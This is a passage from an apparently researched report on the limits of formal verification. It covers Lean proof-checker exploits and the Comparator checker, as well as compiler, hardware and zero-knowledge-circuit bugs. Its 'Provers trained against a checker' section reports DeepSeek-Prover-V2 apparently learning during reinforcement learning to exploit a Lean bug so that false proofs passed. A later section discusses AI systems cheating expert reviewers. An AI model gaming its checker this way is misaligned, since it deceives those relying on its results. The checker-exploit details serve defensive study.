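The second of these checks is the hardest to automate. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), Boris Alexeev calls wrong formalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. Timothy Chow adds that this problem is easier to handle for a famous conjecture than for a technical lemma in a new paper. Experts can agree on a formal version of the conjecture before anyone claims a proof, but a referee who knows little Lean would struggle to compare the lemma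 with its translation.

### What the list of axioms reveals

Lean has three standard axioms: propositional extensionality, the axiom of choice, and a rule about treating equivalent objects as equal. Users can add others. They can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean records the "sorry" as an axiom. The editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel accepts its proof. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, the marks appear even if the theorem depends on an earlier one whose proof is missing. The command "#print axioms" lists every axiom the theorem relies on, directly or indirectly, including any "sorry".

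It also reveals the use of native_decide, a command that proves statements by running compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel do the calculation. Lean adds an axiom that the answer is correct, so the trusted computing base includes Lean's compiler and every fast replacement that programmers have written for a library function.

If the compiled code gives a different result from the logical definition, a user can prove a contradiction. In a tiny example on the Lean forum, James Hanson defines a constant as "true" and tells the compiler to use "false" instead. He can then prove that the constant is true by ordinary evaluation and that it is false with native_decide.

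Lean's own library contained a less obvious mismatch, which the security company Trail of Bits describes in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The mismatch was in a function that extracts part of a string. If the requested byte is at an enormous position, far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire string. Trail of Bits used each version to prove a different value for the same expression, concluded that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and derived Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days.

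The proof had blue check marks, but its list of axioms contained a fourth entry with "native_decide" in its name. This entry means that the proof relies on the compiler, but it doesn't show whether the compiler was wrong. Legitimate proofs can have the same entry. The proofs behind the AI company Harmonic's 2025 Mathematical Olympiad results used native_decide, and Kim Morrison had to review each use by hand before concluding that they were fine.

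Older versions of Lean used the same few axioms for every native_decide proof, so an automatic filter could recognize them from a fixed list. Since version 4.29, the axiom names depend on the theorem. Axiom Math, whose proof-checking service can accept these axioms by name pattern, advises against doing so for untrusted code, because an attacker can give a malicious axiom a matching name.

The listing command can also be wrong. In 2023 Jannis Limperg wrote a metaprogram that produced a proof of False with no suspicious axioms in the list. In Lean 4.19, the command could report no axioms for a theorem whose proof was missing, although Lean printed an error elsewhere. A careful user therefore lists the axioms only after a separate tool has rechecked the proof.

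### When the submission interferes with the checker

Building a Lean file, or just opening it in an editor, can run code that its author wrote, and that code can change files or alter data in the checker's memory. lean4checker catches simple forms of tampering by reading the compiled proof files and sending their contents through the kernel again, but it assumes that those files are well formed.

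*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) showed how to exploit this assumption. Hanson's file put a malformed number into the kernel's data that safe Lean code could never have produced. The number made the kernel's fast comparison routines confirm two contradictory comparisons. Hanson used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and the list of axioms showed only propositional extensionality.

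The file passed lean4checker and SafeVerify, a checker by a forum member called GasStationManager. Both load compiled files, which preserved the malformed number. The official tool, Comparator, rejected the file because it writes the proof out as text and then reads it back. The text had an ordinary number in place of the malformed one, so the proof no longer worked.

GasStationManager released a fix within six hours. SafeVerify was supposed to reject definitions marked "unsafe", but it checked for them only after a step that skipped them. Henrik Böving, a Lean developer, warned that similar attacks were almost certainly possible, for instance with files that point to the wrong parts of memory. He thinks the only consistent defence is never to load an untrusted compiled file. He describes everyday Lean as a fast version that assumes a well-intentioned user.

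Another forum member, Vlad Tsyrklevich, asked why anyone except AI companies should care about rigged proofs. He was more worried that a malicious Lean file could take over his computer. That is the more immediate danger for most users, but competitions and proof bounties need a judge that works without supervision. Lean's developers built Comparator to support competitions in which AI systems submit proofs.

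### How Comparator checks a proof

The person who wants the proof writes a *challenge file*, containing the theorem with "sorry" in place of its proof, and lists the permitted axioms. Someone else supplies a solution file. Lean's *Comparator* describes the steps:

1. Comparator builds each file in a *sandbox*, which restricts what the file's code can read and change.
2. A separate program exports the definitions, statements and proofs as plain data.
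3. Comparator confirms that the theorem is the same in both files, along with every definition its statement uses.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It sends the exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user chooses, through nanoda as well.

The third step catches Rute's trick because the plus sign in the challenge file still means addition. SafeVerify also compares a trusted statement with a submission. When another user redefined the square root symbol to prove √2 = 2, SafeVerify rejected the proof because the two statements differed. Mario Carneiro's proof assistant Metamath Zero separates the two by design, with trusted statements in one file and untrusted proofs in another.

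Comparator's guarantee assumes that the challenge file's imports and the build settings are trustworthy. The user must not have compiled the solution beforehand, since its code could have changed the challenge file. The user must also run Comparator without administrator rights, and the submission must not escape the sandbox. Escape is a real concern because the recommended command includes a workaround for a known sandbox vulnerability. The operating system and hardware must work correctly, and so must at least one of the kernels used. In the false Collatz disproof, both kernels had bugs.

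Comparator also cannot tell whether the challenge states the intended problem. This matters most when the solution has to supply a definition as well as a proof. Suppose the solver must define $P$ and prove that "the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to $P$", where the intended answer is either "true" or "false". The solver can define $P$ as the Riemann Hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. According to Lean's instructions, someone or something else must always check such definitions.

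### Provers trained against a checker

Reinforcement learning can produce such tricks without any human attacker. A language model proposes many proofs, and training makes it more likely to produce outputs like the ones a checker accepts. If the checker has a flaw that lets the model "prove" any theorem, exploiting that flaw earns a reward on every problem. Rute notes that a model that tries millions of proofs can come across such a bug by accident, without any devious plan.

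DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek released in April 2025, is the best-documented case. Its developers published at least three invalid proofs that used "apply?", a command that searches Lean's library for a way to finish the proof. If the search fails, the command leaves a placeholder, which should trigger a warning. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, found that in Lean 4.9.0, a certain kind of error elsewhere in the proof could keep Lean from reporting either the error or the warning. Lean then silently dropped the theorem, so the kernel never checked it.

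DeepSeek's checker apparently relied only on Lean's messages. Huajian Xin, who worked on the previous version of the prover, said that version used warnings and that the new one should use the same method. Listing the axioms would have exposed the false proofs, because Lean would have reported that the theorem did not exist. lean4checker alone would have missed them, since the theorem was not in the file it reads.

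*DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a forum discussion started by Jiang (2025), records how Lean users rechecked the results. Of the 439 proofs DeepSeek had released for MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, 438 passed SafeVerify. The one that failed was in the validation set, so it did not affect the reported test score of 88.9%. The other two false proofs were for PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. DeepSeek claimed to have solved 49 of these problems but had not released the proofs by early May 2025, so outsiders could not confirm the total. InfoQ (2025) quoted the mathematician Elliot Glazer's concern that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense". That was true of the two published examples, but both came from a smaller version of the model, and Rute expected the final total to be close to 49.

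It is less certain whether training taught the model to exploit the bug. Zhu first thought "apply?" and the hidden error appeared together by coincidence. He changed his mind because the smaller model kept using an unrelated function about infinite sets, which happens to cause the kind of error the exploit needs. DeepSeek's paper had presented this habit as a newly discovered skill. But a model that had fully learned the trick could have used it on every problem, and the large model's MiniF2F proofs contain only one example. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how often the trick earned a reward during training.

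GasStationManager recommends using the safest available checker throughout training. Chris Bailey, nanoda's author, objects that rechecking everything would be too slow. Rute suggests using fast checks for most proofs and stronger ones at intervals. The stronger checks would eventually reveal an exploit, but training might already have reinforced it.

### A bet on expert review

In September 2026, two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether a false proof would get past human experts. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and its flaw goes undiscovered for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. The loser pays the winner's chosen charity.

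Both expect AI systems to find more bugs in Lean and use them to cheat. AI companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean, such training regularly produces cheating, and models are getting better quickly. Max, who has worked in cybersecurity, thinks reviewers will miss some of the cheating. People find it hard to spot malicious code by reading it.

Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms professionally, thinks the reviewers have the advantage. They can examine a suspicious proof in many ways, and an exploit that gets past the kernel may fail elsewhere. For example, the Collatz disproof's faulty definition fails in Lean's front end. Code that tampers with Lean also has to call a few distinctive functions, which reviewers can search for. Comparator's exported file contains no code that could interfere with the reviewers' tools.

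His case is strongest for short proofs that exploit a bug. He admits that an exploit inside a very large proof is much harder to find, and AI systems can now write millions of lines. He also says little about wrong statements, which most of his tools would not detect because the proof would be valid. A subtle error in a long chain of definitions therefore looks like Max's best chance. But the terms favour Thomas in one respect, because he wins if a false proof fools everyone for the whole year.

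## Compilers, runtimes, hardware and side channels beneath verified software

A proof that a program is correct describes what the program does on an idealized machine. s2n-bignum is a library of cryptographic arithmetic that Amazon Web Services (AWS) maintains. According to its documentation, its proofs show that if the model machine's memory holds a routine's code and valid inputs, running the model will eventually put the correct answer in the output memory and change nothing outside a stated list. The model machine has registers and memory, but no caches and only one core. It never executes instructions speculatively, and the bits in its memory are never corrupted.

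A program with a valid proof can still fail if the real machine differs from the model used in the proof, or if the code around the program breaks one of the theorem's conditions. Such failures have happened at every level, from the code that reads network packets down to the memory chips.

### Bugs next to the verified code

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) describe spending more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems whose developers had proved them correct. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of a program synchronized on several servers, so the service survives if one server crashes. Chapar is a database that guarantees anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause.

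They found 16 bugs, but none were in the protocols the servers use to coordinate, which are notoriously hard to get right. Eleven were in or around the *shim layer*, the thin unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, but sometimes only part of it had arrived, and the server crashed. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its shim used a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets, so a duplicate could overwrite new data with old.

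One of the eleven bugs came from verified code. Verdi's leader used a recursive function to list the requests that another server had missed. Coq's model of recursion has no memory limit, so the proof did not rule out a stack overflow. The leader overflowed its stack and crashed when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

Three more bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build program ran the verifier on each file and read its output. If the underlying solver crashed, the verifier printed its usual summary, with no errors, and then a line about the crash. The build program stopped reading after the summary, so after a crash it would accept any program, even one that asserted False. The IronFleet download triggered this bug because it paired a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries, and the solver could not start.

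The last two bugs were in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer discarded duplicate requests, and the modified code still passed verification. IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification allowed this but did not consider it a bug, because they had never meant to guarantee that each request would run exactly once.

An April 2026 experiment found a similar pattern, but the bug was one level further down. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests of lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that an AI agent would not assume the code was bug-free, then had the agent attack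 it. Sixteen fuzzers ran the code about 106 million times in 19 hours.

They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they found one in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To create an array of $n$ bytes, the runtime requests $n+24$ bytes. Sizes on a 64-bit machine wrap around at $2^{64}$, so for $n=2^{64}-1$ it requests

$$(2^{64}-1)+24-2^{64}=23$$

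bytes. The program then reads a file into this tiny space as though it had almost no limit, and overwrites whatever lies beyond it. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size field is enough to trigger the overflow, which affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. A file claiming to hold several exabytes also made lean-zip run out of memory and crash. No theorem covers the code that reads these size fields.

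The round-trip theorem could not have ruled out either failure, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker can send anything. The clean result for lean-zip's own code is also weaker evidence for the proofs than it looks, because Lean prevents most memory errors even in unverified programs.

### Proofs that nobody ran

Firefox and Linux both use code from HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library. Bhargavan (2026) recounts its nine-year history in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. The library's developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users reported bugs in the unverified C code around the verified code, such as code that handles byte order on platforms the developers had not tested. Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, develops a newer library, libcrux. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code.

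The security firm Symbolic Software replied the same day. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method of agreeing on secret keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. One step of ML-KEM expands a $d$-bit number $y$ into

$$\left\lfloor\frac{3329\,y+2^{d-1}}{2^d}\right\rfloor,$$

where adding $2^{d-1}$ rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The specification added 1664 instead, which is correct for a neighbouring function that divides by 3329. With $d=4$ and $y=0$ it gives 104 instead of 0. Symbolic Software exaggerates slightly in saying that the two formulas disagree on every input, since both give 0 for $d=11$ and $y=0$.

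Another specification left out a conversion between two representations of a polynomial. The third error was a false lemma that 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit. The default build accepted slow proofs without checking them, and no automated test turned the checks on. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the file with the false lemma as fully verified.

The running code was correct in all three cases, so Bhargavan's claim holds if it refers only to that code. But a proof that never runs cannot reveal a bug in the code. Symbolic Software (2026) also found that proofs for libcrux's digital signatures relied on a false axiom about certain Intel instructions. Such an error is more dangerous than a typing mistake in one lemma because it invalidates every proof that uses the axiom.

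In *Verification Theatre* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code. One was a byte-order bug that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was a 32-bit message counter that returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which makes the library reuse numbers that must never repeat. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in AWS's verified code. He says the two projects differ in how clearly they document their limits and whether they run their proofs automatically.

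### What testing found in a verified compiler

Most proofs about programs concern source code, but the processor runs what the compiler produces. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without a warning.

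One of them was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. It miscompiled this comparison:

$$-1\ \le\ (1\ \&\&\ x).$$

CompCert miscompiled a comparison with −1 on the left and a value of either 0 or 1 on the right. The comparison should be true, but CompCert treated both sides as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295 and makes the comparison false. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, which translates C into the form the proof starts from.

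Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of PowerPC processors. The compiler generated an instruction containing the number −44,432, although the 16-bit field for that number cannot hold values below −32,768. The model omitted this limit, so the proof held even though real PowerPC processors cannot encode the instruction. The assembler rejected it.

After the front-end fixes, Yang and colleagues found no more wrong-code bugs in the development version of CompCert, despite using about six years of processor time. CompCert's proof covers its optimisation stages, where they had found bugs in every other compiler they tested. Their random programs did not use floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory, so the result is weaker evidence for those features.

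### A backdoor that survives recompilation

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a malicious compiler in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It works like this:

1. The attacker adds code to a compiler's source that recognises the Unix login program and inserts a secret password into it.
2. The attacker adds more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions.
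3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the resulting program as the official compiler.
4. The attacker restores the original, clean source.

Recompiling a backdoored compiler from clean source reproduces the backdoor, because the installed compiler inserts it again. Reading the source of the compiler or the login program does not reveal it. A proof about that source would be valid but would not rule out a backdoor in the compiled program.

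David Wheeler's *diverse double-compiling* can detect such a compiler. Suppose we have a compiler program $A$, its source $s$ and an unrelated compiler $T$:

1. Check that $A$ reproduces itself exactly when it compiles $s$.
2. Compile $s$ with $T$ to get a program $A_1$. Its machine code will look quite different from $A$'s, because $T$ chooses different instructions.
3. Compile $s$ with $A_1$ to get $A_2$.
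4. Compare $A_2$ with $A$, bit by bit.

If $A$ is honest, then $A$ and $A_1$ both do what $s$ describes, so they produce the same output from the same input, and $A_2$ is identical to $A$. If $A$ contains Thompson's backdoor, $A_2$ does not, because the backdoor is in neither $s$ nor $T$. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, and also detected a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

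$T$ can have bugs, as long as they don't affect this compilation and $T$ doesn't contain the same backdoor. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, which is some reassurance about accidental bugs. A mismatch can have a harmless cause, such as a compiler that writes the date into its output. A match means only that the program corresponds to its source, so any backdoor in the source will also be in $A_2$.

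### Timing that the theorem never mentions

A compiler can preserve everything a theorem says and still leak secrets. Cryptographers write *constant-time* code, in which a secret never affects which instructions run or which memory addresses they use. To turn a secret bit $b$ into 0 or 1665, as ML-KEM has to, a program could use an "if", but then its running time might reveal $b$. Constant-time code instead computes

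$$(-b)\ \text{AND}\ 1665.$$

In binary, $-b$ is all zeros if $b=0$ and all ones if $b=1$, so the result is 0 or 1665 and the same instructions run either way.

In 2024, Antoon Purnal of PQShield found that some versions of the Clang compiler turned this calculation back into a branch on the secret bit. He recovered a complete ML-KEM secret key on his laptop in under ten minutes by measuring running times. The C standard doesn't specify how long anything takes, so Clang's output was still correct under the standard. A correctness proof like CompCert's would not rule this out, but in 2020 Gilles Barthe and colleagues published a proof that a modified CompCert keeps constant-time code constant-time.

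Bhargavan says libcrux has the same problem and gives no formal guarantee about timing. The developers of mlkem-native, another implementation of ML-KEM, use "value barriers", which hide from the compiler that a variable can only be 0 or 1. They then test the compiled code for leaks, but have no proof about the timing of the parts written in C.

s2n-bignum avoids compilers by using assembly code and proving theorems about the bytes of machine code. Since late 2025, its developers have also published proofs of constant-time behaviour. They extended the model so that each branch, memory access or variable-time instruction produces an event, and they prove that public information alone determines the sequence of events. This still cannot guarantee that the chip takes the same time for every value. Some processors run more slowly when the data makes them use more power, so secrets can affect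 timing even when the instructions do not. The proofs also leave out direct measurements of power.

### Spectre and seL4

Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits a processor's habit of guessing. Suppose an operating system contains this code, where an attacker chooses $i$ and the array $a$ has length $n$:

$$\text{if } i<n:\quad y=\text{table}[64\cdot a[i]].$$

The attacker first supplies many valid values of $i$, so the processor starts predicting that the condition is true. Then the attacker supplies a value beyond the end of the array. While the processor waits for $n$, it proceeds as if the condition were true, reads a secret byte from the forbidden address and uses it to look up an entry in the table. When $n$ arrives and the condition turns out to be false, the processor discards the results, but the table entry stays in the cache. By timing accesses to the table,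 the attacker can find which entry loads quickly and work out the secret.

Spectre does not contradict a proof that code computes the right result, because the registers and main memory end up as a model without speculative execution predicts. It does affect confidentiality. The seL4 operating-system kernel has a proof that secrets do not leak between isolated programs, but according to the seL4 project, this proof covers storage that the kernel manages and excludes timing. The failed assumption was that the model includes every channel through which information can travel, which its developers had already said was false. Spectre made this gap much more serious by showing that an attacker could use it to read memory that should have been out of reach.

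Heiser (2018) presented a defence called *time protection*. When seL4 switches between isolated programs, it clears the caches they would share, gives each program its own part of any cache it can't clear, and makes every switch take the same time. According to Heiser, this removes the channels that Spectre needs to carry a secret from one program to another.

Proving that time protection works requires new kinds of theorem. seL4's original proof shows that the C code gives the same results as a simpler Haskell program, but two programs can give the same results while using different memory addresses. In *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, Liang (2025) works on extending the proof to cover the addresses too.

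### Flipped bits

Memory hardware can also violate the model used in a proof. Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed in 2014 that rapidly accessing one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as *Rowhammer*. It affected 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A program can therefore change data it has no permission to write, and no instruction in the proof's model describes the change.

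A single flipped bit can ruin a neural network. In single precision, flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5, or $2^{-1}$, turns it into $2^{127}$, about $1.7\times10^{38}$, which can outweigh everything else in its layer. In 2019, Sanghyun Hong and colleagues found that most networks they tested had at least one bit whose flip reduced the network's accuracy by over 90%. In large networks, 40–50% of the weights had a bit whose flip reduced accuracy by more than 10%.

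Quantization limits how much a bit flip can change a weight. If 8-bit weights cover −1 to 1, flipping the highest bit changes a weight by at most 1. But Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues needed only 13 well-chosen flips among 93 million bits to cut an 8-bit image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. Flipping 100 bits at random reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, so tolerance of random faults may not protect a network from an attacker.

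In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto produced Rowhammer bit flips on an Nvidia graphics processor and used a single flip to cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. Nvidia recommends switching on error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits but slowed neural networks by up to 10% on the card the researchers tested. Comparing the weights with the verified file when the network loads won't detect a later flip.

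Processors can also miscalculate without an attacker. In 2021, Facebook engineers described a processor core that computed the whole-number part of $1.1^{53}$ as 0 instead of 156. A program that used this calculation to find file sizes treated some files as empty, and data went missing without an error message. Google engineers reported a few miscalculating cores per several thousand machines. A core like this could make a correct proof checker accept a bad proof, though the checker would probably reject it on a second machine.

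### Do these failures discredit verification?

Defenders say the proofs held, because almost all of these bugs were outside the proved part, though a sceptic could say that a proof is of little use to users if the server crashes anyway. The bug reports that Fonseca and colleagues sampled from four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs in a single year, against none in the verified systems. NWQuantum's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that seL4's developers have observed no bugs in its verified code.

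The CompCert result is the best evidence for the defenders, because the same tests found bugs in the corresponding parts of every other compiler. The comparison for distributed systems is weaker because the verified systems were research prototypes with few features and few users. Fonseca and colleagues themselves warn against comparing the bug counts directly. Derek Jones (2017) objected in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* that a fair test would determine which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources, but nobody has run that test.

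The defenders' argument can also become circular if they decide what the proof covered only after someone finds a bug. Verdi's stack overflow happened in code generated from a verified function, yet it counts as "outside" because the theorem did not account for memory limits. libcrux's documentation put the false lemma inside the verified part. A project can avoid this circularity by publishing its exclusions in advance. a16z crypto's *Trust boundary and review guide*, for instance, states that its theorem does not cover timing, speculation, power leakage or hardware faults.

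A clear list of what a proof excludes also makes testing easier. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only the unverified parts and their connections to the proof, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. This works well for accidental bugs, but an attacker needs only one weak layer and gains nothing from attacking the verified part.

### How far down proofs reach

seL4's first proof covered its C code and assumed a correct compiler. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein removed that assumption for the verified C code without verifying the compiler. They translated the compiled program and the C code into a common form and used SMT solvers to show, function by function, that the two agree. If the compiler makes a mistake, the comparison fails. The solvers joined the trusted computing base in its place.

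s2n-bignum's proofs start from the machine code, so its developers have to check that their model describes real processors. An automated test runs random instructions on both the model and the hardware for 30 minutes on eight cores whenever the code changes. A check like this might have exposed libcrux's false axiom about Intel instructions. But another project may assemble the same source with a different assembler, and mlkem-native's developers have seen assemblers swap the operands of an instruction to save space. The result should behave identically, but it is no longer the code in the theorem.

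Errors can also enter where separate proofs are connected. In mlkem-native, C code checked for memory errors by CBMC calls assembly verified in HOL Light, and people copy the conditions between the two systems by hand. For one routine, the HOL Light theorem requires inputs of at most 8,191 in magnitude, which the CBMC condition must express as "less than 8,192". If someone copies a condition incorrectly, both proofs could still be valid but their combination wrong.

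CakeML's developers have gone furthest in verifying these layers. They ran their verified compiler on its own source inside the proof assistant HOL4, which produced a machine-code compiler and a proof that it is correct. This process doesn't rely on an earlier CakeML compiler that could carry Thompson's attack, though the attack could still target the software that runs HOL4. In 2019, Andreas Lööw and colleagues connected this work to Silver, a simple processor that they had also verified. The resulting theorem covers the steps from a program's source code to the processor's circuit design in the hardware language Verilog. They also ran the compiler itself on Silver, implemented on a programmable chip.

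| Project | Lowest level the proof reaches | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Assembly code | Parts of the front end, the assembler and linker, the processor model |
| seL4 | Machine code | About 600 lines of assembly, boot code, cache management, the hardware |
| s2n-bignum | Machine code | The processor model, HOL Light, callers that meet each routine's conditions |
| CakeML on Silver | Circuit design | HOL4, the model of Verilog, the tools that turn the design into a circuit, the chip |

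The figure of 600 lines comes from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. Every project in the table also depends on its specification being correct. Silver is far simpler and slower than commercial processors, and the graphics processors that run most neural networks are more complicated still. Their manufacturers do not publish the circuit designs that a similar proof would need.

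## Missing constraints and other soundness bugs in zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* removes most of these layers from the trusted computing base. Someone runs a program on any machine, even an unreliable one, and sends a short proof along with the result. A small checker uses the proof to confirm that the program gives this result, without rerunning it or seeing the secret inputs. For example, a customer could prove that she is over 18 without revealing her date of birth. zkSecurity, a firm that audits such systems, reports that Google is using the technique for age verification.

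The *prover* makes the proof. The checker, which cryptographers call the "verifier", establishes only that the prover knows a solution to a fixed set of equations. The equations are therefore part of the trusted computing base, and most of the known bugs are in them.

### Witnesses and constraints

The equations use a *finite field*, which here means the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ for some prime $p$. After each addition or multiplication, only the remainder on division by $p$ counts. Real systems often use a prime with about 77 digits, but 7 is enough for an example. When $p=7$, $3\times5=15$ leaves remainder 1, so 5 is the *inverse* of 3. Every number in the field except 0 has an inverse.

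Each equation is a *constraint*, and the whole set is a *circuit*. The *witness* is the list of values the prover supplies to solve the equations, including secret inputs and intermediate results.

Soundness has a weaker meaning here than in the rest of formal verification. Proofs of false statements exist, but finding one should take more computing power than anyone has. Many systems combine all the constraints into a claim that two polynomials are equal, and test it at one random point modulo a prime $p$. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so a false claim passes with probability at most $d/p$. With a degree of a million and a 77-digit prime, that is less than $10^{-70}$. But the test only stops a prover who has no solution to the constraints, so it doesn't help if the constraints allow a solution that they should rule out.

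### A test for zero, modulo 7

Circuits can add and multiply, but they have no "if". To test whether a number is zero, a developer can add a helper value "inv" and write two constraints:

$$\text{out}=1-\text{in}\cdot\text{inv},\qquad \text{in}\cdot\text{out}=0.$$

The output should be 1 if the input is 0, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary code, called the *witness generator*, computes the helper value. For an input of 3, it computes the inverse, 5, so the output is $1-15=0$ modulo 7. For an input of 0, any helper value works, because the first constraint gives an output of 1 regardless.

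A dishonest prover can skip the witness generator and submit any values that satisfy the constraints. This is harmless when both constraints are in place. For example, if the input is 3, the second constraint requires $3\cdot\text{out}=0$, so $\text{out}$ must be 0.

Suppose the developer forgets the second constraint. The prover sets inv to 0, the first constraint gives an output of 1, and the checker accepts a false proof that 3 is zero. By changing inv, the prover can get any output from 0 to 6. A circuit is *under-constrained* if, like this one, it admits solutions that the intended computation would never give.

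Ordinary tests don't catch the mistake because they use the honest witness generator, which always supplies 5, so the tests pass with or without the second constraint.

Developers could avoid some helper values, but the checks would then need more constraints. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of bugs in the most widely used kind of zero-knowledge proof, compares two ways to show that $X$ is not zero. One checks that $X^{p-1}=1$, which takes hundreds of multiplications for a 77-digit prime $p$. The other has the prover supply an inverse $H$ and checks that $X\cdot H=1$, which takes one multiplication. Because extra constraints increase the time and computation needed to produce a proof, developers have a constant incentive to remove any that look redundant.

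Whether a circuit has too few constraints can depend on its specification. In another example from the survey, the prover supplies a square root $s$ of $X$, and the circuit checks that $s\cdot s=X$. Modulo 7, 2 has two square roots, 3 and 4, and the circuit accepts both. That is fine if the application can use any root, but it's a soundness bug if the application assumes there is only one.

### What auditors have found

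Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities reported between 2018 and 2024, mostly from security audits:

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Found in audits | Broke soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 99 | 86 | 94 |
| Proof system | 23 | 7 | 17 |
| Surrounding application | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| Compiler | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Of the 99 circuit bugs, 95 left a circuit under-constrained. In 34 cases, the developer mistranslated the program's logic into constraints. In 25, the circuit did not restrict its inputs, often because the developer expected the code using the circuit to do so. In 14, the program assigned a value without constraining it, as in the zero test.

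These figures partly reflect where people looked for bugs. Auditors are usually paid to examine the client's circuits, not the compiler, and all six compiler bugs came from public bug trackers. Many of the reports had no working exploit, so some of the bugs may have been harmless.

### The missing constraint in Zcash

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom and how much. Its Orchard pool, which opened in May 2022, was missing a constraint for four years. An attacker could have exploited this to spend the same coin repeatedly.

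Spending a coin in Orchard publishes a serial number called a *nullifier*, and the network rejects any nullifier that it has seen before. The nullifier depends on the owner's secret key, so the proof has to show that the spender used the right key. Each coin's address contains two points on an elliptic curve, $G$ and $P$, and the right key $k$ satisfies

$$P=k\cdot G.$$

The circuit computes $k\cdot G$ in a loop of additions. OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026) explains that the code copied $G$ into this loop with a function that assigns a value but adds no constraint. Other constraints forced the copies inside the loop to equal one another, but none forced them to equal $G$.

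Numbers modulo 7 can stand in for the curve. Suppose $G=3$, $k=2$ and $P=6$. A cheating prover picks the wrong key, 4, and secretly uses 5 in place of $G$. Since $4\times5=20$ equals 6 modulo 7, the check passes. The wrong key produces a new nullifier, so the network treats the coin as unspent. Each additional wrong key gives another nullifier, so the prover can spend the coin again each time.

The fix replaced the assignment with a function that also adds the missing constraint. The developer Josh Swihart, quoted in Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* (2026), said the flaw was in "the handwritten rules", not the underlying cryptography.

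Taylor Hornby found the flaw on 29 May 2026, while working for the development group Shielded Labs. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that he used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released the day before, in a targeted review of the circuit. He then wrote an exploit that created unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. Zcash's developers blocked all Orchard transactions on 1 June and reopened the pool with a corrected circuit two days later. The currency lost over 40% of its value, according to BlockSec (2026).

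### Compilers and virtual machines

A *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, or zkVM, lets programmers write an ordinary program instead of writing constraints by hand. Its circuit describes a processor that fetches and executes instructions, so the same circuit can prove the result of any program, and a single missing constraint can affect proofs for all of them. In June 2025, RISC Zero disclosed a missing constraint in its zkVM that let a prover make the machine treat an instruction's two input registers as the same, so 7 − 5 could come out as 0.

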